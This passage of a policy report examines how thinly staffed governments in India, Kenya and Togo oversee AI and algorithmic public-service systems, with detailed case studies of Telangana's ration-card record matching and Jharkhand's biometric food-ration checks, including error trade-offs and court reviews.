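# Overseeing AI agents that deliver public services where state capacity is thin

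## What states delegate to AI, and who would normally check it

AI agents in public services, broadly defined, are software systems that act for a government in its dealings with citizens. They range from a formula that estimates a household's income to a language model (an AI model that produces text) that answers a farmer's question or files an application for her. In India, Kenya and Togo, governments and their partners have used such systems to decide who gets subsidised food or emergency cash, how much a family pays for health insurance, which warnings clinicians see and what advice farmers get.

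Many governments that use AI to deliver public services have thin administrative capacity, meaning too few trained staff, records, auditors or courts to check routinely what anyone does in the state's name. This shortage is a large part of AI's appeal, because a ministry that cannot send an official to every household can use a formula that needs no visit. But the official who would have made the visit would also have noticed a wrong answer, so governments tend to adopt the software where the ordinary checks on it are weakest.

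### What the systems do to a citizen

Some systems score people or match records about them. A proxy means test predicts a household's income or consumption from visible traits such as its roof or toilet, and the programme compares the prediction with a cut-off. Entity resolution software estimates whether separate database records, such as a ration card and a vehicle registration, belong to the same person. A citizen may learn of either system only when a benefit stops or a bill arrives.

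Identity checks happen in person. Biometric authentication compares a citizen's fingerprint, iris or face with a stored record before they receive a service. It checks only whether this is the person on the card, but it does so at every visit, so someone who passed last month can fail this month.

Advisory systems produce text or warnings for someone, such as a nurse or a farmer, who then decides what to do. That person can catch an error before it does harm if they have the knowledge and time to disagree with the system. This safeguard is weak when they turned to the software because there was nobody else to ask.

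Finally, some systems carry out transactions: they submit an application, take a payment or issue a document. The Inter-American Development Bank article *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (2026) treats the step from advising to acting as the important one. When an official uses an assistant, the official makes the decision and is responsible for it. An agent works through several steps towards a goal. To renew a business licence, it might retrieve the registry entry, check the inspection records and pass only the difficult cases to a person. Established procedures usually show who was responsible when an official acts, but the bank expects responsibility to be harder to trace when an agent acts. It also thinks most governments lack the legal, technical and institutional capacity to manage the risks at scale.

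That seems right, though a system's sophistication doesn't determine whether it assists or acts. A simple formula that cuts off a benefit without an official reviewing the case acts on the citizen more fully than the newest chatbot that only gives advice.

### The usual checks, and how thin they are

Overseeing any of these systems involves three jobs: monitoring, correction and accountability. Monitoring means finding out how often the system makes mistakes and whom they affect. Correction means putting a wrong decision right for the person affected, then fixing whatever caused it. Citizens seek correction through recourse, which is any route by which they can have a decision explained, reviewed and reversed. Accountability means that an identifiable official, agency or company has to explain the failure and face some consequence for it. An institution can easily do one of these jobs, or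 only part of one, without the rest. For example, a newspaper can expose an error that it has no power to reverse, and a court can restore one family's ration while leaving in place the rule that removed it.

The ministry that runs a service is best placed to monitor and correct an AI system, since it holds the data and can switch the system off, but it needs staff who can interpret the data. Kenya's Ministry of Agriculture and Livestock Development, in its *Draft Kenya Agricultural Data, Information and Digital Policy* (2026), describes a shortage of qualified data and ICT staff across national agencies and county offices. Some existing staff are on loan from the ICT ministry, and there is little money to retrain anyone in data analytics or AI. An office in that position can run what a supplier delivers but would struggle to test it.

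Ministries also learn from the frontline workers who meet citizens, such as nurses, ration dealers, nutrition workers and farm advisers. But these workers can be scarce. In the *Kenya Agricultural Sector Extension Policy 2023*, the same Kenyan ministry set a target of one adviser for every 600 farmers by 2029, while conceding that the ratio had not improved and that many advisers were close to retirement. Nakuru County has one adviser for about every 1,143 farmers, according to Nation's *How a new agricultural extension policy could transform farming in Nakuru*.

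Extension services are stretched even thinner in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. It has 9,071 extension staff for 31.2 million farmers, or roughly 3,445 farmers each, according to figures that India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare gave Parliament in *Vacancies of Agricultural Extension Officers in Uttar Pradesh* (2025). In Pratapgarh district, the load is close to 9,000. This shortage gives a state good reason to want a chatbot, but it also means that if the chatbot recommends the wrong pesticide, an adviser is unlikely to visit and find out.

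Outside the ministry, the supreme audit institution, which audits government spending and systems, usually has the broadest reach. Kenya's constitution requires the Auditor-General to report on whether public bodies use money lawfully and effectively, and allows the office to investigate complaints from the public. Those powers are formally enough to examine a faulty benefits model, but the office is short of staff and completes fewer audits than it plans. According to its *Auditor-General's Sub-Sector Report* (2025), it had filled 1,802 of its 2,200 approved posts, 1,456 of them with auditors, and issued 2,773 of the 3,433 audit reports planned for 2024/25. The shortfall was mainly in education, where it finished 227 of 920 audits, partly because most public secondary schools did not submit auditable accounts.

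The office is also short of money. The *Auditor-General's Summary Report on National Government 2024/2025* shows that it received KSh 8.23 billion that year against the 10.5 billion it wanted. An office bidding for funds has some reason to put its needs high, but its workload has grown, and the list of bodies it must audit now includes 9,397 secondary schools and 354 hospitals. More worryingly, the Auditor-General wrote that the arrangements for following up audit recommendations are "still not effective", and that many of the same queries return in later years because nobody takes decisive action on them. An auditor could therefore report a faulty AI model and find it still unfixed a year later.

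A data protection authority enforces the rules on personal data, so it could ask a welfare department why it linked someone's ration card to someone else's car. Indian law provides for such an authority, the Data Protection Board. LiveLaw's *India's Data Protection Board* reported that the Board had no chairperson or members as of August 2026, though courts were already treating it as a remedy open to complainants. Appointing members would not have helped immediately, because the Board's powers and people's rights over their own data only take effect on 14 May 2027, according to Mondaq's *MeitY Notifies DPDP Rules Enforcement Timelines and Formation of the Board*.

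Kenya's equivalent is already operating. By January 2026 it had received 9,061 complaints and issued 184 compensation orders, allAfrica reported in *Kenya* (2026). That is about one order for every 49 complaints, but the ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how many complaints had merit or concerned a public body.

Sector regulators, complaints bodies and courts also lack capacity. A sector regulator licenses and inspects a field such as insurance or medicines. Kenya's medicines regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, had filled 188 of its 352 posts in the year to June 2025, according to Radio Generation's *Audit reveals staffing crisis as drug regulator misses key safety targets*. An ombudsman investigates complaints against government bodies, and a human rights commission often does overlapping work. Auditors found that the Kenya National Commission on Human Rights had 135 people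 in its 461 approved posts, The Star (2026) reported.

Courts can order remedies that the other bodies can mostly only recommend. But Kenya has only 826 of the 1,547 judges and magistrates it needs, according to the Auditor-General's figures in Radio Generation's *Government hiring freeze pushes 60 public institutions into staff crisis*, and a family that has lost its monthly grain cannot wait long for a hearing. Such staffing figures make it unlikely that any of these bodies has people to spare for routine software testing, though approved posts are only a plan and an office can do useful work with many of them unfilled.

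The press is the remaining check. Reporters cannot reverse a decision or fine anyone, but they can make an error embarrassing. Kenya's Office of the Auditor-General considers the media a key partner because they report its findings to the public.

### Two ways to be wrong

A system that allocates a benefit can make an exclusion error, where it refuses an eligible person or classes a poor household as not poor, or an inclusion error, where it accepts an ineligible person or classes a household as poor when it is not. If the system sets a price, such as an insurance premium, a poor household classed as not poor is charged too much.

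Suppose a district has 1,000 households, of which 300 are poor and entitled to help. A formula predicts each household's income, and the programme accepts those with a predicted income below a cut-off. The table uses invented numbers, but the pattern it shows is general.

| | Looser cut-off | Stricter cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Poor, accepted | 240 | 180 |
| Poor, refused (exclusion errors) | 60 | 120 |
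| Not poor, accepted (inclusion errors) | 140 | 50 |
| Not poor, refused | 560 | 650 |
| Total accepted | 380 | 230 |

Under the stricter cut-off, inclusion errors fall from 140 to 50 and exclusion errors double from 60 to 120. The programme has changed only the cut-off, and the formula predicts income as accurately as before. Because that prediction is imperfect, any cut-off will leave some poor households on the same side as some richer ones.

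This change removes 150 households from the rolls, 60 of which were entitled to help, and raises the share of poor households going without from 20% to 40%. An official could still truthfully describe it in flattering terms, because the system now classes 83% of all households correctly, up from 80%, and the smaller rolls look like a saving.

Inclusion errors are also hard to compare, because people divide them by different totals. The looser cut-off has an inclusion error of 20% as a share of all households that are not poor, and 37% as a share of the households accepted. Both measures are legitimate, but readers need to know which one a ministry has used to compare its programme with others.

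The same trade-off applies to other systems that control access to a benefit, though "stricter" can mean different things. A fingerprint scanner that demands a closer match stops more impostors but also rejects more rightful cardholders. Software that searches for undeclared assets becomes stricter when it accepts looser matches, because it then flags more people who really own a car, along with more who merely share a name with a car owner. Better data can reduce both kinds of error at once, as can field verification, in which an official visits a person to check their circumstances instead of relying on records. However, these visits require staff, who are already in short supply.

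### Why wrongful refusals stay hidden

Inclusion errors are easier to find than exclusion errors because everyone wrongly paid is on the programme's payment list. An auditor can visit a sample of the people on it and may find, for example, that someone listed as destitute owns a shop. There is often no list of people who were wrongly excluded. Some never applied, and others applied but gave up. Others went home from a ration shop after the scanner failed, and that day's records may look the same as if they had never come.

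Financial audits are poorly suited to finding people wrongly denied benefits, because they start from what an agency spent. A benefit that was never paid appears, if at all, as money saved. The treasury bears the loss from an inclusion error and has accountants to look for it, but the loss from an exclusion error falls on a household that may not know a formula was involved or whom to ask about it. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a system is working. Finding people who were wrongly excluded takes a deliberate search that starts from the population or from the refusals, and somebody has to decide to fund it.

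### Seven deployments

Good evidence is scarce. *Exploring the Potential of AI to Usher in a New Governance Paradigm*, a chapter by Aneja, Gupta and John for the United Nations Development Programme, found few documented uses of AI by governments in Asia and the Pacific with evidence over time. Most came from rich countries such as Singapore and South Korea, or from well-resourced provincial administrations in China. They are a poor guide to how AI would work in a state with one farm adviser for several thousand farmers.

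Seven deployments in India, Kenya and Togo are a closer fit. In the Indian state of Telangana, a record-matching system cancelled food ration cards. Togo picked recipients of emergency aid from their phone records and paid them by mobile money. Kenya sets health insurance premiums with a model that predicts income. India's food programmes check fingerprints and faces. Language models comment on clinicians' decisions in Kenyan clinics, and chatbots advise farmers in India and Kenya. A WhatsApp assistant handles government transactions in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh.

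The seven systems were chosen because together they cover scoring and matching, identity checks, advice and transactions, because they operate where the usual checks are thin, and because each has left some public record of how it works or fails. The last criterion biases the selection, since a system has a record only if somebody looked into it. It is unknown whether the many undocumented systems err less or have just not been examined.

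Several of these systems are simple statistical models or matching rules of a kind that long predates language models. They are not what people usually mean by "AI" now that chatbots are common.

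## Telangana: a matching system that cancelled food ration cards

A ration card entitles an Indian household to subsidised grain, under a programme that covers about two-thirds of the country's 1.4 billion people. To qualify in Telangana, a southern state with more than 30 million residents, a family must earn less than 150,000 rupees a year in the countryside or 200,000 in a town. Nobody in the family may own a four-wheeled vehicle, run a business such as a shop, or hold a regular job. Officials used to check eligibility by visiting applicants and inspecting their documents.

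In 2016 the state added Samagra Vedika, software that combines a resident's records from as many as 30 government databases into one profile. A private company, Posidex Technologies, first built it for the Hyderabad police to profile people of interest. The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation carried out with Al Jazeera, reports that the food programme began a pilot in 2016 and that most of the state's welfare schemes used the software by 2018. The rules still required verification in person, but officials now also had to check whether the software classified the applicant as eligible. They had to supply reasons and evidence only if they overrode it.

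### How the software links two records

Telangana linked its databases mainly by name and address, which clerks write in different ways. In a technical explainer on the system, Amnesty International gives the example of "N Radha Murali Krishna" and "N Radha Muralee Krishna". A search for identical entries would treat them as two people. Entity resolution software instead estimates how likely they are to be the same person. Amnesty describes the usual steps, but Samagra Vedika's exact settings are not public.

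The software first cleans the records, for instance by putting names and addresses into a standard form. It then sorts them into blocks of broadly similar entries and compares only the records within each block. This reduces the number of comparisons, since Telangana had more than 380 million records and comparing them all with one another would mean checking about 72 quadrillion pairs.

The software scores each remaining pair of records by how closely their details agree. Samagra Vedika appears to use name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name, but only name and address appear in every database. If a vehicle record has no date of birth, the software has little information to distinguish two men with similar names in the same neighbourhood.

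Somebody then has to choose a threshold, the score above which a pair counts as a match. A lower threshold catches more real car owners, but also more people who only share a car owner's name.

Finally, the software groups the matched records into a profile and marks the claimant as ineligible if anything in it breaks an eligibility rule. The state also linked each resident to their spouse, parents, siblings and known associates, according to a finance ministry survey quoted in The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana’s poor of food rations amid lockdown* (2020). Since the ration card belongs to the household, one wrong match can leave the whole household without its grain.

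### Why so many flags can be wrong

A matcher that rarely makes mistakes can still produce a list with many errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state checks 5 million households, 3% of which own a car. The matcher identifies 95% of the owners and wrongly links a car to 2% of the other households.

| | Own a car | Do not own a car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 150,000 | 4,850,000 | 5,000,000 |
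| Flagged as owners | 142,500 | 97,000 | 239,500 |
| Not flagged | 7,500 | 4,753,000 | 4,760,500 |

About 40% of the flags are wrong, even though the matcher classifies 98% of all households correctly. Car owners are so rare here that even a small error rate among everyone else produces a large share of the flags, which is known as the base-rate problem. If 30% of households owned cars, the same matcher would produce 1,425,000 right flags and 70,000 wrong ones, so fewer than 5% of the flags would be wrong.

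Checking more databases wrongly flags more eligible households, because each check can produce a false match. If ten checks each wrongly flagged 0.5% of eligible households, and their errors were independent, together they would wrongly flag almost 5%.

This makes Telangana's published claims about accuracy look weaker. The government has said that it tags a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of all cases, and that it has corrected most of those errors. That is a good result if "all cases" means all flags, but if it means everyone checked, the wrong flags could outnumber the right ones.

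Jayesh Ranjan, the top civil servant in the state's IT department, said in South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) that the algorithm's efficiency in filtering out spurious applications had risen from 84% to as much as 95%. If he meant the share of spurious applications that the algorithm catches, the figure matches the 95% in the invented example, and 40% of the flags could still be wrong.

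A list like this could still help a state with few inspectors. In the example, officials could visit the 239,500 flagged households instead of all 5 million, and a wrong flag would mean a wasted trip. A wrong flag does far more damage if the state cancels a household's ration card based on the flag alone.

Amnesty suspects the state had a financial reason to accept more wrong flags, since it had to find enough fraud to justify the cost of the software. It points out that the state's presentation to the World Bank opens with the money saved and mentions false accusations only much later. The motive is plausible, but it isn't evidence of where anyone set the threshold.

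### Bismillah Bee's car

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, peels garlic for a living and shares a three-room house with 12 relatives. Her family's old card let her and her husband buy up to 12 kilograms of rice at one rupee a kilogram, when the market price was about 40. The state cancelled that card in 2016. She applied for a new one and waited more than four years. In 2021, officials turned her down for owning a four-wheeled vehicle.

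The vehicle belonged to Syed Hyder Ali. Samagra Vedika had wrongly matched him with her husband, Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller who was dying of mouth cancer. No official visited their home, where the mistake would have been fairly obvious.

Bee got help from the Association for Socio-Economic Empowerment of the Marginalised (ASEEM), a Hyderabad charity. She found the car's registration number and traced its real owner. The officials accepted that the algorithm was wrong, but refused her again, saying her family earned too much. According to the Pulitzer Center investigation, that wasn't true either. By January 2024 she had gone without the ration for more than seven years.

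A better matching system would have prevented the first refusal but perhaps not the second. Officials in several Indian states told a reporter from The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian journalists, that they follow the algorithm because people lie and hide their wealth. An official who believes this has little reason to change a decision because of a cramped house or a convincing story. Field visits should be a safeguard, but they lose much of their value if the official thinks the database records wealth that a visitor can't see.

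Other applicants had similar trouble. Maher Bee, whose husband has one leg paralysed by polio, applied in 2018. Three years later officials rejected her for owning a car, which her husband could not have driven. The Hans India's *Hyderabad* reports that ASEEM and the Human Rights Law Network said they had found applications that officials rejected without a visit. The department had turned down 106,818 applications in a single July. One of its officers replied that the applicants were ineligible for reasons such as not being poor enough, but added that many had migrated and their details were unclear. Unclear details are a reason to look more closely, and it is hard to see how they could show that a family is too well off for subsidised rice.

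### How many cancellations involved the software

Telangana cancelled 1,861,171 ration cards from 2014 onwards, most of them before the Samagra Vedika software reached the food programme in 2016. Reports on the software still often cite the full total as a measure of its effects. An affidavit from the state's civil supplies department, which The Caravan obtained, gives 1.171 million cancellations in 2014, 521,000 in 2016 and 40,684 in 2019.

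That leaves at most about 690,000 cancellations in which Samagra Vedika could have played a part, and the department had other reasons for many of those. It used 17 criteria, including a death, a move away or a cancelled Aadhaar number (India's national identity number, linked to a person's biometrics). It also cancelled cards that nobody had used for six months. The chairman of the state's civil supplies corporation defended this by saying that dealers steal and sell the grain allotted to unused cards. But Fatima Begum lost her card under this rule even though her family had tried to use it and failed the shop's fingerprint check.

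The number of families that lost a card through a false match is therefore unknown. The petition that reached the Supreme Court lists around ten wrongful exclusions. Al Jazeera's reporters visited three of the families and confirmed that Samagra Vedika had wrongly tagged them. The true number is surely higher, because few families could have found out about a false match, let alone joined a court case. The best-documented cases, including both Bees', are also rejections of new applications. The state rejected 142,086 new applications between 2014 and 2019.

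Whatever the reason for a cancellation, the state generally didn't tell the family, who found out at the ration shop. A department official admitted to The Caravan that the law required a notice, but said that sending one was impractical with so many cards to cancel. Sending notices to everyone on a computer-generated list would still have been far cheaper than visiting them, and the replies would have shown where the matching was going wrong.

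### What the state disclosed, and how it defended the system

Reporters requested Samagra Vedika's source code and data formats under India's Right to Information Act. The IT department refused, saying the company had "rights over" them. The Act protects trade secrets but allows disclosure where the larger public interest warrants it. Amnesty International notes that the department never weighed that interest. Officials offered a reporter from The Reporters' Collective a demonstration, but they showed her slides at high speed and would not let her record or copy them.

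In 2023, Amnesty tried to work around the refusal by testing EntityMatch, the general-purpose Posidex product on which Samagra Vedika is based. It planned to run the software on fabricated records containing a known number of true matches. By varying the records, the researchers could have counted the software's mistakes and checked whether they affected some groups more than others. They gave up after a year's work, chiefly because access cost too much. The test would have been less informative about Telangana's system than about the product, because the state has its own data and may use a different threshold.

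The state could measure the error rate more directly by visiting a random sample of flagged households, which would not require anyone to see the code. Ranjan said various departments had checked samples and found "very high levels of accuracy". Neither the state nor Posidex has published data that would let anyone confirm this.

His main defence was that the old system was worse. He told Al Jazeera that in-person checks depended on officials' discretion and were opaque, corrupt and open to misuse, whereas Samagra Vedika was transparent and accountable. His complaint about the old system has some merit, because officials in India's welfare programmes have long diverted subsidies, and an inspector who can grant or refuse a card can also ask for a bribe.

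But the software left officials plenty of discretion. They could still leave Bismillah Bee's application undecided for four years, then find a new reason to refuse her when the first no longer held. Matching records also can't stop theft later in the supply chain. Maher Bee said she was paying 10 rupees a kilogram, instead of three, for rice that dealers had siphoned off from the same scheme. Nor did the software make decisions more transparent. A citizen can at least argue with an inspector, but S Q Masood of ASEEM said that local officials, who used to give people answers, now "just don't know".

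Ranjan also told South First that Al Jazeera had found only one case of a genuine applicant losing out. By then, his own government had approved thousands of families in a review ordered by the Supreme Court.

### The court-ordered review

Masood had gone to the Telangana High Court in April 2020, during the first pandemic lockdown. The next month, the court told the state to reissue cards it had deactivated without notice, but two of the families named in the case still had no card that August. In March 2021 the court dismissed his petition because the lockdown had ended, and he appealed.

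In *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors* (2022), two judges of the Supreme Court of India ordered the state on 27 April 2022 to visit families and check all cards cancelled under directives that the central government issued in 2016. They also ordered the state to consider cardholders' appeals without undue delay, and its most senior civil servant to explain what visits, if any, had taken place before the cancellations.

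The order doesn't mention an algorithm. The News Minute reported that Masood's lawyer had argued that the state used one to cancel cards without hearing from the families. The state's lawyer replied that the cancellations were part of a nationwide exercise, according to Deccan Herald, and the judges said the state should have been more cautious. They therefore ruled on how the state had treated cardholders but not on the software.

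The state received 491,899 applications for review. By July 2022 it had processed 205,734 and approved 15,471 of those, or 7.5%. These numbers do not establish the Pulitzer Center article's conclusion that at least 7.5% of the cards were wrongly rejected, or its conclusion that the error rate is therefore much higher than the government's figure of under 5%.

The approval rate among applicants can't be assumed to hold for the families who didn't apply, because the applicants were not a random sample of those who lost cards. Eligible families had more reason to apply, which would push the approval rate up. But the poorest may never have heard about the review, and some would have moved or died in the years since they lost their cards. About three-quarters of the roughly 1.9 million cards in the petition do not appear among the applications. Masood later told South First that the state had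 reported 1 million people applying again, which would still leave out about half.

The department was also reviewing its own decisions, so it had an interest in upholding them. Masood thought it had resisted restoring cards in 2020 because that would have meant admitting its method was flawed. In Bismillah Bee's case, the department conceded a mistake and still upheld the refusal. On the other hand, counting approvals could overstate the number of wrongful cancellations, because a family that was too well off for a card in 2016 might have become poor by 2022.

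The review also covered cancellations made for any reason, so 7.5% isn't an error rate for Samagra Vedika. The government's 5% refers to vehicles and houses being tagged to the wrong person, so the two figures can't be compared.

In its review, the department found 15,471 families eligible for food that they had not been getting. If it approved the remaining applications at the same rate, the total would be about 37,000 families. The true number of wrongful cancellations could be much larger. According to The Reporters' Collective, a similar database called Family ID led to 63,353 people losing their pensions in the northern state of Haryana, and the chief minister admitted that 44,050 of them (70%) were eligible. The two programmes differ too much for that rate to serve as an estimate for Telangana.

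Telangana had found it impractical even to send notices, but its review processed more than 200,000 applications within about three months of the order. If officials actually visited those households, the state had more capacity for checking than its earlier conduct suggested.

### New cards and a bigger profile

A new state government took office in December 2023 and kept the software, using it to screen applications for new ration cards. This mattered to families who had won in court. In November 2023 the High Court had found Maher Bee eligible for a card, but she would get one only when the state next issued new cards.

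Large-scale issuing of new ration cards began in 2025. Officials verified applications door to door, checking for vehicles and looking at electricity bills, according to *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door*. *Telangana minister orders quick action on fake, old ration cards* reported that the state also ordered physical checks on 96,240 existing cards that the central government had flagged. Visiting households is a much safer way to use a list of flagged cards, provided the officials are willing to believe what they see.

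Murthy's *Telangana* (2025) reported more than 2.8 million ration card applications in the year to mid-July. By then the state had issued over 560,000 new cards, bringing the total to 9.56 million households, according to South First's *‘No bribes, no brokers’* (2025). A year later, Deccan Chronicle's *Ration Card e-KYC Mandatory by July 31; No Deadline Extension Yet* reported 10.54 million cards covering 34 million people, though cardholders had to pass a new identity check to keep their benefits. In August 2026 the state began replacing the cards with "smart" ones that carry a QR code (Hindustan Times, *Telangana CM Reddy launches smart ration cards for 10.5 million families*, 2026).

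The number of cards has grown by about 1.5 million since early 2025. Some of the new cardholders are probably families who were excluded earlier, but the totals don't separate them from newly formed households or first-time applicants. In January 2025, ASEEM was still asking the government to resolve old complaints and comply with High Court orders on ration cards, according to *Hyderabad NGO urges Telangana govt to enhance new ration card system*.

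Meanwhile the state plans to profile its residents more thoroughly. In May 2026 Chief Minister Revanth Reddy ordered officials to create a Unified Card for every citizen, with an AI-based system that tracks all the benefits each person receives. He wants it to eliminate the "human interface" in welfare delivery, according to News On AIR's *Telangana CM orders officials to create “one stop multi purpose Unified Card”* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Revanth Moots AI-Based Unified Card For Citizens In Telangana* reports that it is also meant to help identify ineligible people. AI screening has spread to housing too. In July 2026 an AI-based "360-degree" check ruled out applicants for government homes in the town of Jammikunta, according to Andhrajyothy's *ఏఐ చూస్తోంది.. జాగ్రత్త* (2026), a Telugu report whose title means roughly "AI is watching, be careful".

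The Unified Card might reduce false matches. Reddy asked officials to consider a state identity number and to merge in data from a recent caste survey, according to Telangana Today's *Unified Card for every citizen of Telangana to track welfare benefits* (2026). If every database held the same reliable number, the state would no longer need to guess whether Syed Ali was Syed Hyder Ali. But someone would first have to attach the right number to hundreds of millions of old records, which poses the same matching problem. A mistake at that stage could affect a family in every scheme that uses the card, and with the human interface gone, the family might have no official to show their house to as evidence of the error.

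## India's identity checks for food: fingerprints and faces

Indian families with a ration card still have to prove who they are each time they collect grain. In most shops they put a finger on a scanner, and a machine compares the print with the one stored under their Aadhaar number. By July 2026, 99.8% of ration shops had the equipment for this, according to the Press Information Bureau, the central government's press office. Since July 2025, women who collect food under a separate nutrition programme have also had to pass a face check.

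Both checks are meant to stop people from collecting food in another person's name, and dealers from recording food as handed over and then selling it. Neither tests whether a family is poor, which Telangana's record matching was meant to determine.

### From enrolment to a bag of rice

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) describes how the fingerprint check worked in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India that introduced it from August 2016. At least one person named on the ration card first had to link their Aadhaar number to it at a camp or a government office. In the shop, the dealer typed the card number into a machine, which listed the family members with linked numbers. The dealer selected whoever had come, and that person pressed a finger on the scanner. The machine sent the print over the mobile network to the central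 Aadhaar database for checking. After three failed attempts, the customer could ask for a one-time password by text message. If either method worked, the dealer entered the sale and handed over the grain.

About 15% of Jharkhand's shops had offline machines that stored fingerprints for later without checking anything on the spot. In most of the others, a family could go home without grain if any part of the identity check failed.

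The process can fail often even when each step is quite reliable. The figures below are invented, and each percentage applies to the households that passed the previous step.

| Link | Success rate | Households stopped | Households remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 10,000 |
| Someone has an Aadhaar number | 99% | 100 | 9,900 |
| The card has a linked number | 98% | 198 | 9,702 |
| The scanner works | 98% | 194 | 9,508 |
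| The network call goes through | 97% | 285 | 9,223 |
| The fingerprint matches | 97% | 277 | 8,946 |

No step fails more than 3% of the time, yet 1,054 households, more than a tenth, leave without food. The 479 turned away by a scanner or network failure can make another trip tomorrow. Most of the other 575 will fail again next month because their cards will still be unlinked or their fingertips still worn. Family size also matters, because a family of six may have several people who can try the scanner, while a widow living alone has no one else to try it.

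The one-time password comes after the fingerprint, so it can help some of the last 277 households but none of those that failed at an earlier step. If half of those 277 have the registered phone with them, more than 900 households still go without. Jharkhand didn't provide a manual override, where the dealer checks a paper card and writes down the sale. An override could serve all 1,054 households, but it would also let a dishonest dealer write down sales that never happened, so a government worried about theft might not want one.

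### What fingerprints changed in Jharkhand

Jharkhand let the researchers randomise the order in which its sub-districts got the machines. Of the 132 in the experiment, 87 got them first and 45 waited until April and May 2017. The sample represented 15.1 million people with ration cards. The researchers tried to survey 3,960 households four times. They measured leakage as the difference between what the state's records showed it had sent to the families' shops and what the families said they had received.

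In the areas still without machines, 20% of the value sent never reached households. Most of the loss came from the 15% of households that got nothing in a given month, nearly all of them real families who wanted their grain. At most 3% of the listed households were "ghosts", people who exist only on the list and whom officials often blame for such losses.

The fingerprint check didn't reduce leakage. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.7% to a rise of 6.6% of the value sent, which rules out a large improvement. This is unsurprising, because at this stage the state still sent every shop its full quota. A dealer could no longer fake the fingerprint of a customer who never came, but still kept her grain.

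The amount of food the average household received didn't change either, but the cost of collecting it, counting both time and fares, rose 17%. Wasted trips doubled, from 0.13 to 0.26 per household per month.

The share of households getting nothing rose by 2.4 percentage points, or nearly 300,000 people when the researchers extrapolated to the districts outside the experiment. That estimate is statistically weak, since it is significant only at the 10% level. The evidence is stronger for the 23% of households whose cards had no linked Aadhaar number at the start. Their chance of getting nothing rose by 10 percentage points, and they tended to be poorer and less educated than the rest.

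Critics had worried most about remote villages with a poor signal, but the effects there were no worse than elsewhere. The checks failed because of problems with the link between people's identity numbers and their ration cards, which a one-time password could not fix.

### When the state subtracted the missing grain

The machines gave Jharkhand a usable record of how much grain each shop had handed out, which the state had lacked. In July 2017 the state added a second step, called reconciliation, in which it subtracted the grain each shop should still have had in stock from that shop's next delivery.

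Suppose a shop's customers are entitled to 100 sacks a month. The dealer hands out only 85, but the state keeps sending 100. After eight months the records show 120 sacks in stock, so the state sends nothing in the first month of reconciliation. The dealer should hand out 85 from the storeroom and have 35 left, so the state sends 65 the next month and 85 a month after that. An honest dealer's customers notice no difference, but if the dealer has been selling the spare 15 sacks every month, the storeroom is empty and customers get nothing that first month.

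Jharkhand counted stock from the day each shop first used its machine, so shops in the early areas had to account for 11 months of undistributed grain, and those in the late areas for two months.

| Effect of reconciliation | Early areas | Late areas |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in value sent to shops, first month | 37% | 19% |
| Share of that fall borne by cardholders | 34% | 22% |
| Fall in value sent, four-month average | 17% | 9% |
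| Share of that fall borne by cardholders | 49% | 34% |
| Rise in people receiving nothing, first month | 13 points | 4.3 points |

Leakage fell, but dealers passed much of the loss on to their customers. In the first month, an additional 1.2 to 1.7 million people got nothing. The range depends on when the districts outside the experiment received their machines. Adding the 300,000 from the fingerprint check, Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point, or 10% to 13% of the people their sample represents. Deliveries recovered over the following months, so many of them may have missed only one or two rations. For an average household, a month's ration was worth about 14% of the rural poverty line.

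The researchers also found that people had "signed" by fingerprint for more grain than they said they got. The scanner can't detect this because it checks the customer's identity, not the weight of the grain. Under reconciliation, customers have a reason to sign for more than they get, because the recorded amount determines how much grain the shop will receive next month.

Both dealers and cardholders hated the policy, and the state suspended it after four months.

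### Did the checks reduce theft?

Jean Drèze, an economist who has long studied India's food programmes, disputed the findings with several co-authors in Ideas for India, an economic policy site. His team had surveyed 890 Jharkhand households in June 2017 and concluded that the fingerprint check brought "pain without gain". Drèze and his co-authors agreed that the experiment confirmed this, but objected to how the researchers who ran it had summarised the rest.

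In a tweet announcing the study, Muralidharan wrote that requiring Aadhaar considerably reduced leakage. In the randomised part of the study, the researchers found no reduction. Leakage fell only after reconciliation began. Because reconciliation started everywhere at once, the researchers had to compare leakage in each area before and after.

Drèze and his co-authors also doubted that the fall meant much, calling it "a temporary recovery of past leakages". When deliveries stopped, some dealers handed out grain they had been keeping back, which narrows the gap between what the state sends and what families receive only until that grain runs out. The researchers added that reconciliation requires complete sales records but not fingerprints, so smartcards might be more reliable.

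They note that before reconciliation, a dealer, the only person who could informally override a failed scan, might give rice to a widow whose worn fingerprints never matched, since the rice cost him nothing. After reconciliation, any grain he gave her without a successful scan would still count as stock in his shop, and the state would deduct it from his next delivery.

Muralidharan and colleagues defended their interpretation in a published reply and kept it when they revised the paper in September 2021. In the revision, they describe the evidence on reconciliation as quasi-experimental and accept that supporters and critics of the checks were each partly right. They argue that most of the harm came from how Jharkhand managed the change, and estimate that the state could have cut leakage by 77% without reducing what families received if it had ignored grain that went missing before July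 2017.

They got this figure by using the difference between early and late areas to predict what would happen in a shop with no recorded backlog. Drèze and his co-authors consider the estimate very speculative. The extrapolation isn't wild, because 15% of shops had backlogs of less than a tenth of a month's supply, but it assumes that having the machines for longer mattered only through the size of the backlog. Dealers with nine extra months of practice might also have become better at getting round the machines.

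The best support for this argument comes from Andhra Pradesh, which introduced biometric smartcards for welfare payments over several years and allowed manual payments throughout. After two years, fewer than half of payments used biometrics. In an earlier experiment there, the same researchers found that leakage fell and beneficiaries were no worse off. Of the people surveyed, 93% had a favourable opinion of the scheme, compared with 44% in Jharkhand. Cash payments and grain shops differ too much for the comparison to isolate the effect of allowing manual payments, but it shows that a state can reduce theft without refusing everyone who fails a scan.

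There is little dispute left about the fingerprint check alone, since both teams found drawbacks and no benefit. It is still unclear whether reconciliation works in the long run, because Jharkhand reintroduced it in August 2018, after the study's data end.

### Cancelling the cards that had no number

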